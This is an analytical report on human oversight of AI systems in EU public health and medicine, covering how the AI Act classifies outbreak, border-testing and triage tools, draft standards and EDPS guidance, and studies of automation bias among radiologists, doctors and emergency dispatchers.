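Epidemic forecasting usually falls outside the oversight duty for the same reasons as outbreak detection. A model that predicts next month's flu admissions does not dispatch anyone. The distinction is finer when managers use forecasts to allocate staff, as the Commission's two wildfire examples show. The Commission classifies software as high-risk if the software predicts how a fire will spread and clearly recommends where to put crews, even though it only supports staff in their decisions. It exempts software that interprets weather risks ahead of a probable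 emergency to help managers pre-position firefighters, because human analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities.

During an epidemic, a forecast would probably be exempt if a planning team used it as background for next week's ambulance rota, but high-risk if a dispatch centre used it to decide where to station crews that night. Between these cases, the classification depends on how directly the forecast leads to a deployment. Which health teams count as "emergency first response services" is also uncertain, since the Commission leaves that largely to national law. An ambulance crew clearly belongs to one, but a team of epidemiologists investigating an outbreak may not.

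Annex III does not list the monitoring of health misinformation. Health agencies use AI to follow what people say about vaccines or treatments and to find false claims that the agencies should answer. In a survey reported in *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* (Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 34 experts on communication in health emergencies put such "social listening" among AI's three greatest opportunities in their field. An error could lead an agency to label a correct report of a side effect as false, or to overlook a rumour that keeps people away from a clinic. Yet the AI Act does not require the agency to assign anyone to look for such errors.

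If the agency answers rumours through a chatbot, other rules apply, and people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty starts for systems that reach the market after that day. The duty does not require anyone to check the chatbot's answers. However, if a chatbot assesses how urgently someone in a mental-health crisis needs help, the Commission classifies it as an emergency triage system under point 5(d).

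### Border testing and Greece's Eva system

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the system. In reinforcement learning, a system uses the results of its earlier choices to improve later ones.

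Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with details including where they were coming from, their age and their sex. Eva used these details to group travellers into types and estimated each type's infection rate from recent test results. It then selected travellers to test, within the number of tests available at each entry point. Most tests went to types with high estimated rates, but Eva reserved some for types with little recent data. Without those tests, it could have missed a rise in infections among travellers it had stopped testing.

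Officials set the testing capacity at each entry point and used Eva's estimates, among other information, to decide which countries' travellers had to bring a negative test result. Eva selected the individual travellers to test.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based only on countries' published epidemic statistics would have. Greece did not run random testing at some borders and Eva at others, so these alternatives were modelled. The comparisons are good evidence that targeting helped, but the exact size of the gain depends on the model.

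The AI Act did not exist in 2020, but under the European Commission's draft, a similar system today would probably be high-risk under point 7(b). The draft applies that point to software that uses biometric readings and recent travel history to flag a person for medical checks. It excludes software that flags an incoming group, such as everyone on a particular flight, if every member is then tested or quarantined. Software that selects individuals within the group based on their own features is still covered.

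Eva estimated risk for groups, and two travellers of the same type had the same estimated risk. It then applied these estimates to individual travellers' forms to select some of them for a test. The Commission considers a system high-risk when it applies a group-level indicator to an identifiable traveller to produce a risk flag or triage decision, so a provider could not easily rely on the argument that Eva never assessed a person. The Commission also regards applying an indicator in this way as profiling, which means the exemption in Article 6(3) would not be available.

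It is not entirely clear which authorities point 7(b) covers. It refers to "competent public authorities" in migration, asylum and border control, and the Commission's examples of these are border, visa, asylum and immigration bodies. The list does not include health ministries, but it is not exhaustive. The Commission also gives the example of infectious-disease flags at the border, which suggests that it intends to cover health checks there, whichever authority runs them.

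The distinction between individuals and groups has the odd effect of leaving some public-health systems outside point 7(b) even though their errors affect more people. A system that selects individual passengers for a swab needs an overseer, although a passenger selected by mistake loses a few minutes and perhaps spends some time in isolation. If a model wrongly sends an entire flight into quarantine, it can disrupt the lives of 180 people, but that system is outside the point. The distinction does address discrimination, since a measure that applies to everyone on board does not single out passengers by age or sex, but it does not address the risk that the model is wrong about the flight.

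### What applies outside the category

An institute whose system is not high-risk still has to support its staff's AI literacy and follow data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation allows the use of health data without consent for reasons of public interest in public health, such as protection against serious cross-border threats, if a law provides suitable safeguards. Guidance from the French data-protection authority, CNIL, may also be relevant to social-media monitoring. Chassang and colleagues report that it recommends that developers who collect data from websites use only content that is visible without an account and that users have clearly chosen to make public. These rules protect the people whose data an institute collects, but they do not include a procedure for finding missed outbreaks.

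EU legislation on health threats encourages the use of AI. Regulation (EU) 2022/2371, on serious cross-border threats to health, calls on ECDC to develop a digital surveillance platform that uses AI for data validation, analysis and automated reporting. ECDC's founding regulation, as amended in 2022, promotes using AI to compile and analyse surveillance data. Regulation 2022/2371 requires data-protection risks to be considered when developing the platform, but its article on the platform does not set out how staff should check the AI's results.

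People do control one later step, the alert that a national authority sends through the EU's Early Warning and Response System. The authority sends it within 24 hours of becoming aware of a threat that may affect more than one member state and need a coordinated response. It is unclear whether an authority is "aware" of a signal that its software has raised but nobody has read. ECDC's own rules for episomer, which provide for named reviewers and two experts on duty, do not stem from Article 26, and another institute could use a similar tool without adopting similar rules.

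International ethics guidance covers these systems whatever their legal category, but it treats oversight only briefly. Chassang and colleagues compared texts from UNESCO, WHO and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and drew nine principles from them. Human oversight is part of the second principle, on human-centred AI, rather than a principle of its own. It appears there as a need for mechanisms that let experts review and override outputs. They add that public-health professionals and citizens should be able to accept or reject recommendations based on a model's predictions. They mention that user-friendly interfaces and decision trees could help, but do not specify what either would contain for an outbreak team.

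UNESCO and WHO wrote their original texts mainly for governments and policymakers. The expert group wrote first for AI researchers and developers, and gave them a checklist for assessing their own systems. Neither audience includes duty officers at public-health institutes. Chassang and colleagues conclude that the existing principles and tools need more practical guidance focused on public health. They also consider technical standards especially necessary for AI that is not a medical device.

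Specialists have given human oversight some support, though not as their first priority. Mahl and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a series of anonymous surveys and can respond to the group's earlier answers. In 2024 they invited 171 experts in areas such as public health, risk communication and AI. Fifty-four, from 27 countries, completed the first round and 34 completed the second. The panel's answers produced seven principles for responsible AI: equity, safety, transparency, human-centricity, privacy, accountability and leadership. Human oversight appears only under transparency, as something a system's design should allow.

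In the second round, each of the 34 experts chose the three actions they considered most important for responsible use from a list of 18. Half chose regulatory frameworks, 44 per cent continuous monitoring and 29 per cent AI guidelines. Human-in-the-loop systems came next, with nine experts (26 per cent). The other 25 may still have supported them, because each expert could choose only three actions and continuous monitoring may itself involve people checking a system's output.

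The panel also rated how likely seven scenarios were within five years. It gave the highest average score, 4.35 out of 5, to a scenario in which AI becomes more accurate and needs less human oversight. Nearly half the original participants rated their own knowledge of AI as basic, so the score is weak evidence of what the technology will do and better evidence of what people in the field expect. An agency that shares this expectation may be reluctant to pay for overseers that no law requires.

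## Why were the details left out, and who in the EU was meant to supply them?

The AI Act leaves most practical details of oversight open, partly because of how the EU writes product law. Other reasons are that the Act covers many sectors, requires oversight in proportion to risk, and operates under treaties that leave health services to the member states. Legislators expected standards bodies and the European Commission to supply much of the missing detail, but their work is unfinished and mostly addresses providers.

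### Why the Act leaves out the method

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2021-5* (2021), guidance from a committee of national device authorities, explains that EU product law sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act works the same way. Article 14 requires a system to let an overseer override its output, and a standard can then specify how the provider should build and test that function.

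This explains the lack of detail in providers' duties better than in deployers', because the way a hospital schedules its staff is not a product feature. The European Commission has requested AI standards on ten topics, including human oversight, and describes the standards as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance. None of the topics concerns how a deployer should staff its oversight, so a hospital cannot expect the standards to define the "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires.

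The same articles of the Act apply to software that screens job applicants, sorts emergency calls and reads mammograms. No single time limit would suit all of them, which is a good reason to avoid fixed numbers. But the Act's breadth doesn't explain why it lacks general duties. It could have required every deployer to set its own limit on cases per shift, record overrides and measure its catch rate.

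The Act could also have been more detailed and still proportionate. A uniform procedure would be excessive for some systems and too weak for others, but a specific rule can vary with risk. For example, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), requires that if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs cover the period until someone can identify and attribute that harm. In breast screening, that would be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

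The treaties limit what the EU can demand of hospitals. Article 168(7) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes member states responsible for organising health services, including "the allocation of the resources assigned to them". An EU rule that every screening centre must employ a certain number of radiologists would be hard to reconcile with that. But the treaty cannot be the whole explanation, because Article 26 of the AI Act gives employers and banks the same freedom as hospitals to organise their staff, and Article 168 does not apply to them. Article 168 also doesn't prevent the EU from requiring providers to report how long reviewers needed for each case during testing, or justify leaving the EU's own agencies, such as ECDC, without instructions.

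### Who benefits from the flexibility, and who does the work?

Deployers need some freedom to decide how to oversee AI. If the Act had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, health services could not adopt the MASAI trial's arrangement, in which one radiologist read most examinations. The EDPS also writes that the right form of oversight depends on the context, the task and the risks.

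The disadvantage is that every hospital has to design its own oversight, often for a product that other hospitals also use. A small clinic knows less about the software than the company that tested it, and may employ nobody who has designed an oversight procedure before. Two clinics could use the same software with very different checks, and neither would learn which worked better.

Standards also give providers a legal advantage that deployers lack. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, so a public authority that doubts its compliance has to prove otherwise. A hospital that has carefully designed its own procedure gets no such presumption.

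The person closest to the system may then take the blame for its failures. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the damage to the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This could happen to a radiologist who misses a cancer because her hospital gave her too little time per image.

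The law could keep the flexibility and reduce the burden. It could require each hospital to set its own workload limit, write it down and check whether it works, and require providers to supply the data hospitals need to set it.

### The European standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, are writing the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. They first covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists this combined version. On 11 March 2026, ISS listed a new project, prEN 18229-3, for transparency and human oversight. The version of Part 1 that CEN sent out for comment on 28 May covered only logging. Transparency is now in Part 2, which leaves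 Part 3 for human oversight alone.

These changes have already made some advice out of date. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to the combined draft of Part 1 as the relevant standard in development.

Germany's standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026, and DIN gave 7 October as the end of the German comment period. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on the time available to react, on overload, and on systems where nobody can intervene in real time. It groups oversight measures into three kinds:

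- retrospective review of outputs;
- intervention when an alert prompts it;
- continuous monitoring.

An outbreak tool could need the first two, since a duty officer who only responds to alerts will miss outbreaks that trigger no alert. The draft also covers testing for automation bias and treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions.

The section on measures that a provider leaves to the deployer may matter most to hospitals. Its headings include conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own precautions. Firm limits would restrict how much risk a provider could pass on to a hospital by simply telling it to have a radiologist check the output.

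The standard's headings mention reviewers' competence and independence only in the part on remote biometric identification, the one area where the Act requires two people. No heading mentions staffing levels or catch rates, although the section on overload may affect how many outputs one person can handle. DIN describes the standard as not specific to any sector and intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A public-health institute that buys a tool is therefore not its main audience.

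The timing is tight. CEN plans to publish Part 1 on 30 May 2027, about a year after sending it out for comment. If Part 3 also took about a year from the start of the German comment period, it would appear in August 2027, about four months before the oversight duties begin for Annex III systems and a year before they begin for medical devices. The European Commission must then review the standard and cite it in the Official Journal, which could cause further delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) nevertheless advises companies not to count on another extension.

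ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for comment in Germany until February 2026. Deployers may find it useful once it is final, but following an international standard does not in itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission says it prefers to build on international standards where they match the Act, and it has asked for new standards where they do not.

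### Guidelines from the European Commission

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act, in particular Articles 8 to 15, which include the article on human oversight. It does not specifically mention Article 26, so the Commission could meet this requirement while giving hospitals little guidance on how to assign overseers.

The Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 by late 2026. Its draft guidelines from May are meant to help people decide whether a system is high-risk, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) from Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) lists human oversight measures among their topics, which suggests they also cover those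 articles. But their worked examples fit the narrower purpose, since they deal with human involvement mainly to explain why it does not change a system's category. A dispatch centre could learn from such guidance that it needs an overseer, but not what the overseer should do.

The Commission has moved faster on transparency than on human oversight. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission published 43 pages of guidelines on 12 November 2026 about telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The transparency duties had applied since August, which may explain why the Commission issued that guidance first. A health agency with a public chatbot now has detailed advice on how to disclose that the chatbot is AI, but not on how staff should check its answers.

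### Advice for makers of medical AI

Medical-device authorities have given a more direct but short answer. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, answers questions about how the device rules and the AI Act fit together. The AI Board, which represents the member states on the AI Act, also endorsed it. The document is not legally binding, does not represent the Commission's official position and is written mainly for manufacturers.

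Two of its answers concern human oversight. Under the first, manufacturers should build in operating limits that the system cannot override, make the system responsive to its human operator, and allow people to intervene in critical decisions. They should also define and document the oversight mechanisms so that health professionals and institutions can supervise the device appropriately. The document does not explain what "appropriately" means in a clinic.

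The second answer treats oversight as a way to control risk, subject to the order of priority that device makers already follow. They must first make the product safe by design, then add protection such as alarms, and only then rely on safety information for the user. The document does not discuss mammography, but by its logic, software that hides its marks until a radiologist has recorded her own reading would be a better control than a warning about automation bias in the manual.

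It also warns that intervention can be dangerous. Stopping a highly autonomous surgical device during a critical step could put the patient at risk, so the software should not allow a person to interrupt it then. A general rule that staff must always be able to stop a medical AI system immediately would therefore be unsafe. This supports leaving some decisions to each product's designers, but it has little bearing on breast screening, where a radiologist can ignore the software's marks without putting the woman in immediate danger.

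The document distinguishes a "deployer" under the AI Act from a "user" under the device rules, who can be any health professional or layperson using the device. A manufacturer that writes instructions only for users could therefore overlook the hospital that has to organise oversight. For further detail on the duties for high-risk systems, the document refers readers to the Commission's future guidelines and to the harmonised standards.

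### Twelve assumptions the EDPS disputes

In its 2025 paper on automated decisions, the EDPS gives a fuller account of what can go wrong and rejects twelve common assumptions about the technology, the people who supervise it and how the two interact.

| Assumption | The EDPS's objection |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions it was designed for | Real conditions vary, so it also needs safeguards that stop it working outside them |
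| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to hand them over |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Recommendations shape the options that people consider |
| A supervised decision is not automated | It is in effect automated if the person mainly defers to the system |
| Operators have the authority to disagree | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
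| People and machines do better together | The combination can be slow, biased and inflexible |
| Operators have the means to override | The controls or information may be inadequate |
| Explanations improve oversight | A clear explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Subtle errors escape reviewers, and organisations may test less |
| Operators know what to do | Many organisations give them no clear protocol |
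| Operators are able to do it | A passive monitor may not be ready to take over |
| Operators have the right intentions | Their employer may reward speed over accuracy |

In several of the paper's examples, people had the formal power to intervene. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An arrangement like this could satisfy a rule that required only an override function.

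In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared income records to find people who might have been overpaid welfare. Staff were responsible for checking the debt notices before the agency sent them, but targets were based on the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. A screening centre could create a similar problem if it judged radiologists only by the number of images they read.

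In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case summaries. They chose the right treatment less often when software recommended the wrong one and gave a limited but easily understood explanation. Explanations therefore need testing on the people who will use them. The EDPS cites other research in which well-designed explanations reduced over-reliance.

The EDPS chose most of its cases to illustrate failures, and many come from policing, transport or welfare. They show how oversight can fail in practice, but not how often it does.

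### What the EDPS proposes instead

The paper's first remedies are for the organisation to give operators decent working conditions, enough time to review each case, and confidence that overriding the system will not damage their careers. The EDPS does not specify how long a review should take, because that depends on the judgement involved. For example, confirming that an image shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver has broken the law.

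Training should cover how the system works, what the operator is allowed to do, and examples of the system's failures. According to research cited by the EDPS, seeing a system fail during training can reduce automation bias. Operators also need to know which errors matter most. In breast screening, a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests, but a missed cancer can be fatal. Where time allows, operators can record their own judgement before seeing the system's output.

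The EDPS also proposes a "four-eyes" check, in which two people assess important decisions. They can work in sequence, with the second person reviewing the first one's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other has decided. Working in parallel reduces the chance that one opinion will influence the other. In a mammography programme, the same AI marks could influence two radiologists even if they never saw each other's notes, so a parallel check would be more independent if at least one of them read the image without the software.

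When there are too many outputs to check individually, staff can review a sample. The EDPS warns that such reviews happen after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors that affect small groups. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk or the system's uncertainty is high. It also describes a technique from X-ray screening that keeps reviewers alert, in which software inserts fictional threats among the real images and then tells the operator whether she spotted them.

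Outside auditors should check the people who use the software as well as the software itself. Auditors of Viogén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone does not show that the officers deferred too much, because the tool might often have been right. To determine that, an auditor would have to look at what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

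The EDPS also draws on Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", designing oversight on the assumption that overseers can be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of oversight tests. Overseers would have narrow mandates, and the people affected could challenge the organisation in court. The EDPS adds that these people should be able to report problems through appeals and feedback forms. That would be difficult in outbreak detection, where residents of a town may never know that software missed a cluster of infections there.

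The paper calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works, but it does not propose a minimum share of errors that overseers should catch. It also argues that human oversight cannot make up for fundamental flaws in a system.

### The EDPS checklist, ECDC and the EMA

In May 2026 the EDPS turned these ideas into a self-assessment for EU institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is not a formal compliance tool and does not determine where the law requires oversight. It does, however, address most of the practical questions that the AI Act leaves open. Its suggestions include:

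- a maximum workload for each operator per shift, with no other tasks during oversight work;
- independent checks by more than one person for decisions with a high impact on individuals, and a procedure for settling disagreements;
- authority to halt the whole system if operators suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal;
- records and analysis of every override;
- regular tests in which testers insert errors and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond;
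- audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10 per cent;
- performance indicators, such as the share of errors that operators detect, with regular reports to management.

The list leaves the workload limit and the target for error detection to each institution. It also suggests testing operators periodically without the software, which could help them keep their skills, but it has no item on maintaining a manual service for when the system is off. Its firmest advice is that if people have to intervene frequently to prevent harm, the institution should fix the underlying problem before putting the system into use.

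The checklist's audience includes ECDC and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines and monitors their safety. The checklist names neither, but both are EU agencies, and the EDPS supervises how they handle personal data. The EDPS also supervises EU institutions under the AI Act, so its suggestions may carry more weight than voluntary advice usually does.

ECDC's procedure for episomer, its social-media tool, already names the staff who review alerts. To follow the checklist, ECDC would also limit the number of alerts per shift and record when and why an officer dismissed one. It could insert a fake cluster of posts to see whether staff noticed it. The checklist recommends auditing negative as well as positive outcomes, so ECDC could check some of the places and days where episomer raised no alert.

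The checklist is an imperfect fit for outbreak alerts because it covers systems whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals, and an alert usually concerns a place. ECDC might reasonably decide that some items, such as appeals, make little sense for episomer. The EMA would face the same question if it used AI to sort reports of suspected side effects, because each report concerns a patient but the resulting decision may be about a medicine that thousands of people take. The checklist is not aimed at national institutes and hospitals, although they are free to use it.

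### The stricter draft for medicine factories

The EU has drafted more specific rules for one neighbouring field, the manufacture of medicines. Draft Annex 22 would add a section on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. Its provisions are explained in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari. The European Commission and an international group of medicine inspectorates consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to the EMA, which expected a final version by the end of 2026. It was still a draft in early November.

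The draft covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity in manufacturing. For these critical uses, it accepts only models that do not change during operation and always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes generative AI and large language models. For less critical work, manufacturers may use generative AI if qualified people are responsible for checking that its outputs are suitable.

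Its most unusual feature is an explicit trade-off between testing and human review. A manufacturer that tests a model less because an operator makes the final decision must include the operator's responsibility in the model's intended-use description. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, it may have to review every output. The AI Act contains no comparable link between how well a provider has tested a system and how closely people must check it.

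Annex 22 would also require measuring the performance of the process that a model replaces. An expert in that process would approve the acceptance criteria before testing, and the criteria would have to be at least as high as the measured performance. The draft suggests that the model could label low-confidence results "undecided" and send them to a person.

Bhandari describes a case that shows the limits of checking outputs one at a time. A pharmaceutical company used AI to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating, which looked plausible on its own. When the company compared several months of ratings, it found that problems from one site had always been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the model scored events lower when words such as "sterile" were missing.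 The account comes from a single adviser and does not name the company, but the pattern resembles that of the American model that underestimated Black patients' needs.

The draft can be more specific partly because it covers one industry, whose inspectors and companies already use detailed quality procedures. That supports the argument that the AI Act's breadth limited its detail, but it suggests that health authorities could write more precise rules for a single service. Before introducing the software, a breast-screening programme working to similar rules would measure how many cancers its radiologists found. It would require at least the same performance afterwards and monitor how consistently each radiologist reviewed the software's output. The programme would still have to decide how many radiologists it needed for this, because the provisions Bhandari describes set no staffing level.

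## How often do people catch an AI system's errors?

In two small mammography studies, readers found about four in ten of the cancers that an AI system or an earlier reader had missed. Other experiments have found lower and higher rates. A hospital can't assume that its own reviewers would match any of these rates, because the result depends on the kind of error, the reviewer's experience and how hard the output is to check. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted errors or chose sets of cases with many errors, so errors were far more common than they would be in routine work.

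### Doctors using language models

The newest trials involve large language models, which generate text in response to questions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, although the data are compatible with a gain of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

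The trial tested both cues together, so nobody can tell which one helped. The case ratings were averages from three other language models, so the doctors were partly relying on those models to decide when to distrust the AI. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light could make that mistake more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an earlier trial of how much wrong advice harms diagnosis, conducted with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and their preferred diagnosis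 was right in 90.5 per cent of cases. For doctors given the flawed set, the figures were 73.3 and 76.1 per cent. Since half the cases in the flawed set contained no planted error, the gap between the groups probably understates how much the errors reduced accuracy in the other half.

Neither trial directly measured how often doctors caught the AI's errors. The assessors graded the doctors' reasoning, and because consulting the AI was voluntary, a doctor could avoid an AI error by never reading the output that contained it.

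One trial in real clinics found no sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. This result is reassuring about everyday use, but the comparison did not test what doctors would do with a wrong recommendation. The notes could also be similar because the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

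### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied how second readers handle the first reader's mistakes. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI product read each case first and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and could accept or dismiss them, or add their own.

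The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader caught 20 of these misses (38 per cent). The first reader raised a false alarm in 394 readings, and the second reader corrected 193 of them (49 per cent). These totals combine mistakes by people and by the software. The second reader also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked.

Reviewers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong opinion from a colleague, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8 per cent) than when a colleague did (85.0 per cent), because the software raised more false alarms to begin with and the reviewers' extra scepticism didn't fully make up for them.

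In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans. Where the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of scans unremarkable without the software and 23.3 per cent with it. The fall was smaller among moderately experienced readers, from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent, and the figure for very experienced readers did not change. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the study is too small to show that the AI's errors don't influence experts.

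Unlike a false mark, a cancer that the software misses gives the reader no mark to examine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of such cancers. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI. The typical reader found 71 per cent of the cancers the AI missed when working unaided, but 39 per cent when using the software. The absence of marks seems to have reassured readers who would otherwise have spotted the cancer. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, and Sánchez treats its result as an early signal. It is still the most worrying result here for a screening programme, because nobody recalls a woman for further tests if both the software and the radiologist miss her cancer.

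Much of this research builds on a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

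| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in a real programme would probably perform differently, because the AI was simulated, nearly a third of its suggestions were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers. Later researchers have filled some of these gaps by studying commercial software, missed cancers and advice from language models. They have confirmed that wrong outputs mislead clinicians, but the size of the effect varies widely between tasks.

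Wrong advice from other people can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion could therefore also be misled.

### When staff reject a correct output

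People can also override an AI system that is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined this with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres in London. The researchers replaced the second human reader with Google software. When the centre's rules called for it, for example because the first reader and the software disagreed, a pair of readers made the final decision, a step known as arbitration. The researchers used more than three years of later records to see which women were diagnosed with cancer.

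The software had correctly flagged 93 women with cancer for recall, but the arbitrators decided not to recall them. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening. Another 28 were found between screening rounds and 52 at the next round, so recalling these 80 women might have led to an earlier diagnosis.

The arbitrators had good reasons to be cautious. Before arbitration, neither the first reader nor the software had recalled 88.2 per cent of the women without cancer. Arbitration raised the share not recalled to 96.8 per cent, sparing roughly 3,900 women unnecessary tests. The software had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. In those cases, a radiologist who judged the marked tissue healthy was right about that tissue, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in the image. Overall, the arrangement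 with AI performed no worse than two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set in advance.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 American doctors work on difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

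Emergency dispatchers faced the same problem under time pressure. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, second by second, whether someone's heart had stopped. When the software flagged a possible arrest, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. After exclusions, the researchers compared calls with and without alerts among 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

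Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the cardiac arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no faster with the alerts. Dispatchers who saw alerts still missed 22 arrests that the software had identified.

The dispatchers failed to act on useful warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias, where staff follow a mistaken system. More than 80 per cent of the alerts were false, which may have led dispatchers to discount them, but the trial did not test why they responded as they did. Its result therefore can't show how often dispatchers would catch the software's errors, such as an arrest that triggered no alert.

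### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

Warning staff about automation bias might make them ignore more good advice, while urging them to heed alerts might make them follow more bad advice. Detection theory, which analyses how people pick out signals from noise, helps explain this trade-off. It treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called discrimination, separately from how readily she objects. A reviewer who objected to every output would catch all the errors but show no discrimination.

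The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs wrongly challenged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. Someone who objects at random has a d′ of zero, and a higher value means the person is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, so its results are approximate.

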